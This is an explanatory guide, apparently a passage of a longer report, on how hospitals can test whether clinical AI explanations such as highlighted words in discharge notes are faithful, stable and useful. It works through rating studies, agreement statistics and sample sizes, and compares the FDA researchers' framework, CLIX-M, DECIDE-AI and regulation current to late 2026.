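| A doctor decides whether to delay a discharge | Decisions on cases that the model gets wrong |
| A developer looks for shortcuts | Whether the explanation reveals a shortcut planted on purpose |
| A hospital checks how a model treats a subgroup | Whether the global explanation predicts the model's behaviour on new patients from that subgroup |

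The team should also set the pass marks now, because people who have seen the results can easily persuade themselves that a low score is good enough.

### Step 2: test faithfulness and stability

The team can run some tests with only the model and stored notes. For highlights, the basic test is to delete the highlighted words and check whether the model's output changes more than it does when random words are deleted. For a written explanation, the team can remove a fact it cites from the note and run the model again.

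Another check is to try the explanation method on a transparent model whose workings are already known. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends this. The toy pneumonia model served this purpose and showed that Shapley values can highlight a denied fever. Failure on a small model is a clear warning, though a method that passes may still fail on a large one.

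The team should also compare explanations for several outputs, including ones the model rejected. In an example from Rudin's criticism of heatmaps, the heatmap for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the one for why it might show a transverse flute. Similarly, if a coding model highlights the same words for pneumonia and for heart failure, the highlights do not explain why it chose either code.

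To test whether an explanation is stable, the team changes details that should not matter, such as the format of a date or the order of two unrelated paragraphs, and repeats any method that involves random sampling. When Lago and colleagues altered the radiation dose in artificial breast X-rays or rotated the images, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the model's accuracy remained stable.

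Stability alone proves little, because a program that always highlights the first line of a note is perfectly stable. The team should also make an edit that changes the note's clinical meaning, such as deleting "no" from "no fever". If the model's output changes but the explanation does not, the explanation has missed something that affected the output.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) suggests recomputing a global explanation on many random samples, each with about 70% of the data. If "infarct" ranks between second and fourth in nearly every sample, while "pain" ranks anywhere from third to fortieth, the hospital can rely on the rank of "infarct" but not on that of "pain".

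### Step 3: choose cases that include errors

If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 randomly chosen cases will contain only about ten errors, which is too few to show what the explanations look like when the model is wrong. The team should sample correct and incorrect outputs separately, and include both false alarms and missed cases.

Suppose raters find a misleading highlight in 2 of 50 correct outputs and 15 of 50 incorrect ones. The raw rate is 17%, but this overstates how often clinicians would see a misleading highlight, because half the sample consists of errors. Weighting by the model's real error rate gives

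0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 30% = 6.6%

The team should report the 30% as well as the 6.6%, since wrong outputs are where a misleading highlight can do the most harm.

The sample also needs separate quotas for rare conditions and patient subgroups. It should include long notes, copied text, denied symptoms and notes from different wards, because these can all affect highlights. Missed codes need a different check because a coding model displays nothing for them. The team must test whether coders still notice those diagnoses when highlights direct their attention elsewhere.

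### Step 4: have clinicians rate the highlights blind

At least two clinicians, or professional coders if the system assigns codes, should rate every highlight independently. They should not know how the program chose it or whether the model was right. They should first judge whether the highlighted text supports the output, then read the rest of the record and judge whether the highlight was misleading. The second judgement would catch a highlighted "possible pneumonia" that a later note rules out.

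Some of the highlights shown to raters should be random passages from the same notes, matched to the real highlights in number and length. Discharge summaries contain so many medical terms that random passages will sometimes look convincing, so the acceptance rate for real highlights alone would make them look better than they are. If raters accept 70 of 100 real highlights and 40 of 100 random ones, the acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher for the real highlights, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 43.

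A text search for the name of the diagnosis is harder to beat than random passages, as the CAML ratings showed. Highlights that beat only random passages may still help a coder, but the hospital could get the same help from simpler software.

Raters will disagree about some highlights. Suppose two raters judge 100 of them as follows:

| | Rater B: supportive | Rater B: not supportive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
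| Rater A: supportive | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A: not supportive | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each rater calls 70% of the highlights supportive, so two raters who made their choices at random at that rate would agree on 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42% the raters achieved:

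κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 100 highlights, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the raters had agreed that 78 highlights were supportive and 2 were not, and disagreed on the other 20, with each rater calling 10 of them supportive, they would still have agreed on 80%. But chance agreement would have risen to 79%, and kappa would have fallen to 0.05. The team should therefore publish the whole table. It should also keep the original ratings, because raters who discuss their differences may end up agreeing almost perfectly, which doesn't show that others would judge the same way. Nor does agreement show that the ratings are correct, since both raters can be wrong.

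### What a clean result proves

Suppose the raters find no misleading highlight in 100 cases. The true rate could still be about 3%. If it were exactly 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the upper 95% limit after *n* cases without a misleading highlight is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when *n* is large.

| Cases, none misleading | True rate could be as high as |
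|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 3%, a coder who handles 60 cases a day would see nearly two misleading highlights a day, even with only one highlight per case. The first row applies to subgroups. If only ten of the 100 patients have a rare condition, a clean result gives almost no reassurance about that condition.

The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the hospital will see. If the team has deliberately included more errors, it should calculate separate limits for the correct and incorrect outputs.

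### Step 5: test decisions, including wrong outputs

Good ratings do not show that an explanation improves decisions. To test this, one group of clinicians should see the model's outputs alone and a similar group should see the same outputs with explanations. Comparing explained outputs with no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. A third group could see the outputs with uninformative (placebic) explanations, to test whether any text or colour has the same effect.

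The study must include wrong outputs, in random order, and report how often clinicians accept them. This requires more clinicians than most studies recruit. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong outputs without explanations, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353 decisions on wrong outputs

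One clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of decisions by different clinicians. If each clinician judges *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between those decisions is ρ, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wrong outputs per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs 512 decisions, or 52 clinicians. The typical study that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 25 clinicians in total.

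A study usually needs fewer clinicians if each one works both with and without explanations, on different patients. Several hospitals could also share a study. If the model is right 90% of the time, each clinician would have to review about 100 ordinary cases to see ten wrong outputs, so the study will have to include extra cases that the model gets wrong. Too many of these, though, may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work.

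The same study can compare ways to present the explanation. Hatherley and colleagues describe designs that make users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the model's. These designs may reduce over-reliance, but they take time, so the study should measure both effects. A small trial in routine care should follow, because clinicians treating real patients face interruptions that a written case does not reproduce.

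### Step 6: repeat the tests after every update

A retrained model can be as accurate as the old one and still produce explanations that highlight different words. Changing the explanation software, the threshold for colouring a word or the hospital's note template can also alter what clinicians see, even if the model stays the same.

The team can keep a fixed set of notes and rerun the automatic tests from step 2 after each change. If, for example, an update changes the top highlighted passage in 60 of 500 notes, raters can review those 60 and a sample of the others instead of starting again. The team needs to repeat the decision study when an update substantially changes the explanations, the display or the model's errors. A hospital that rents a language model from a company should ask for notice of new versions, or it may not know when to run the tests.

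### What the published frameworks contain

Three published frameworks cover different parts of this procedure. Lago and colleagues propose testing consistency first, then plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. Developers record the results on a scorecard, along with the method, the intended users and known failures. Only the usefulness stage requires a study with medical professionals, who may do the task with and without the explanation.

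Lago and colleagues want plausibility and fidelity tested independently, but they require a method to pass both, as well as consistency, before medical experts assess its usefulness. This may keep experts from seeing a faithful but implausible explanation that exposes a shortcut, as in their own example of a classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image. A developer looking for errors should investigate when plausibility is low. Their demonstration covers only these three criteria, on 150 artificial X-rays, so it does not show that either of the two heatmap methods helps radiologists.

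CLIX-M, a checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, has 14 items for reporting how researchers evaluated an explanation. Clinicians rate the explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, and Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three scores. An explanation can be relevant without being actionable. For example, a long hospital stay may raise the predicted risk of deterioration, but a doctor cannot change how long the patient has already stayed. Researchers also compare the main features behind true and false positives and negatives, which can show why a model fails.

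The checklist does not include a deletion test or any other direct test of faithfulness. Its "correctness" item compares explanations with a ground truth, using overlap with known relevant regions for images, which is closer to measuring plausibility. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (2026) reports that no validated instrument yet covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance, and that CLIX-M still needs testing in clinical settings.

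CLIX-M also sets no general pass mark, so researchers can interpret it generously. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* (2026), a study of blood glucose prediction, had clinicians compare the model's decision paths with standard protocols and checked its thresholds against the literature. It concluded that the patterns reflected mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations, and so met the checklist's plausibility requirement. Agreement with protocols and published research supports plausibility, but it cannot establish that a correlation is causal. Brankovic and colleagues warn that popular methods such as SHAP and LIME do not establish causes.

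DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first small studies of an AI system in live patient care. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) report that 151 experts from 18 countries contributed to the guideline's 27 items. The final group left out interpretability because some experts doubted its practical relevance and there was no generally accepted way to measure it. They also left out users' trust, which had no accepted measure either. A study can therefore follow DECIDE-AI completely without assessing the AI system's explanations. Vasey and colleagues also stress that following the guideline does not make a study good, since researchers can satisfy an item by stating that they did not do something and why.

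| | FDA researchers' framework | CLIX-M | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Testing and reporting explanations | Reporting how explanations were evaluated | Reporting early clinical studies of AI systems |
| Stability | Tested first | Included | No item specific to explanations |
| Faithfulness | Tested directly | No direct test | No item |
| Clinicians' judgement | Expert marks, then a user study | Four-point ratings, preferably by several experts | Human factors, but not the quality of explanations |
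| Decisions with and without the explanation | Suggested as one way to test usefulness | Not required | Not required |
| Pass mark | Left to each application | Left to each application | None |

None of the three covers the whole procedure. A hospital could use the FDA researchers' tests for step 2, the CLIX-M scales for step 4, and DECIDE-AI to report a first trial in routine care. It would still have to add random highlights, a sample with enough model errors, and its own pass marks.

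### What regulators require in late 2026

The FDA's guidance on decision support, the EU AI Act and the US rule for certified health records software mostly concern the information that users receive. None of them expressly requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, describes when US law exempts software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

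1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, which can include discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about care without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring explanations. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. Developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether their software meets the criterion. Such a test could show that doctors understand a highlighted note, but they might understand it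 equally well if the highlighting were unfaithful to the model.

Software that supports urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours therefore remains a device. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance is non-binding and does not set out the requirements for software that remains a device. The FDA may ask for more evidence when it reviews such a product.

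Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to supply instructions. Where applicable, these instructions must describe what the system can do to explain its output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies only to listed uses, including emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare services. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which excludes many diagnostic tools.

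An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, but neither article sets a test for the explanations.

In the United States, the health department's 2024 HTI-1 rule applies to companies that sell certified health records software. From January 2025, companies that supplied predictive models with that software had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each model, including its intended use, training data and measured performance. This information describes the model as a whole and does not explain individual predictions. The companies also had to manage risks such as poor intelligibility. In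 December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital buying software should check which version of the rule applies and ask for the model information in its contract.
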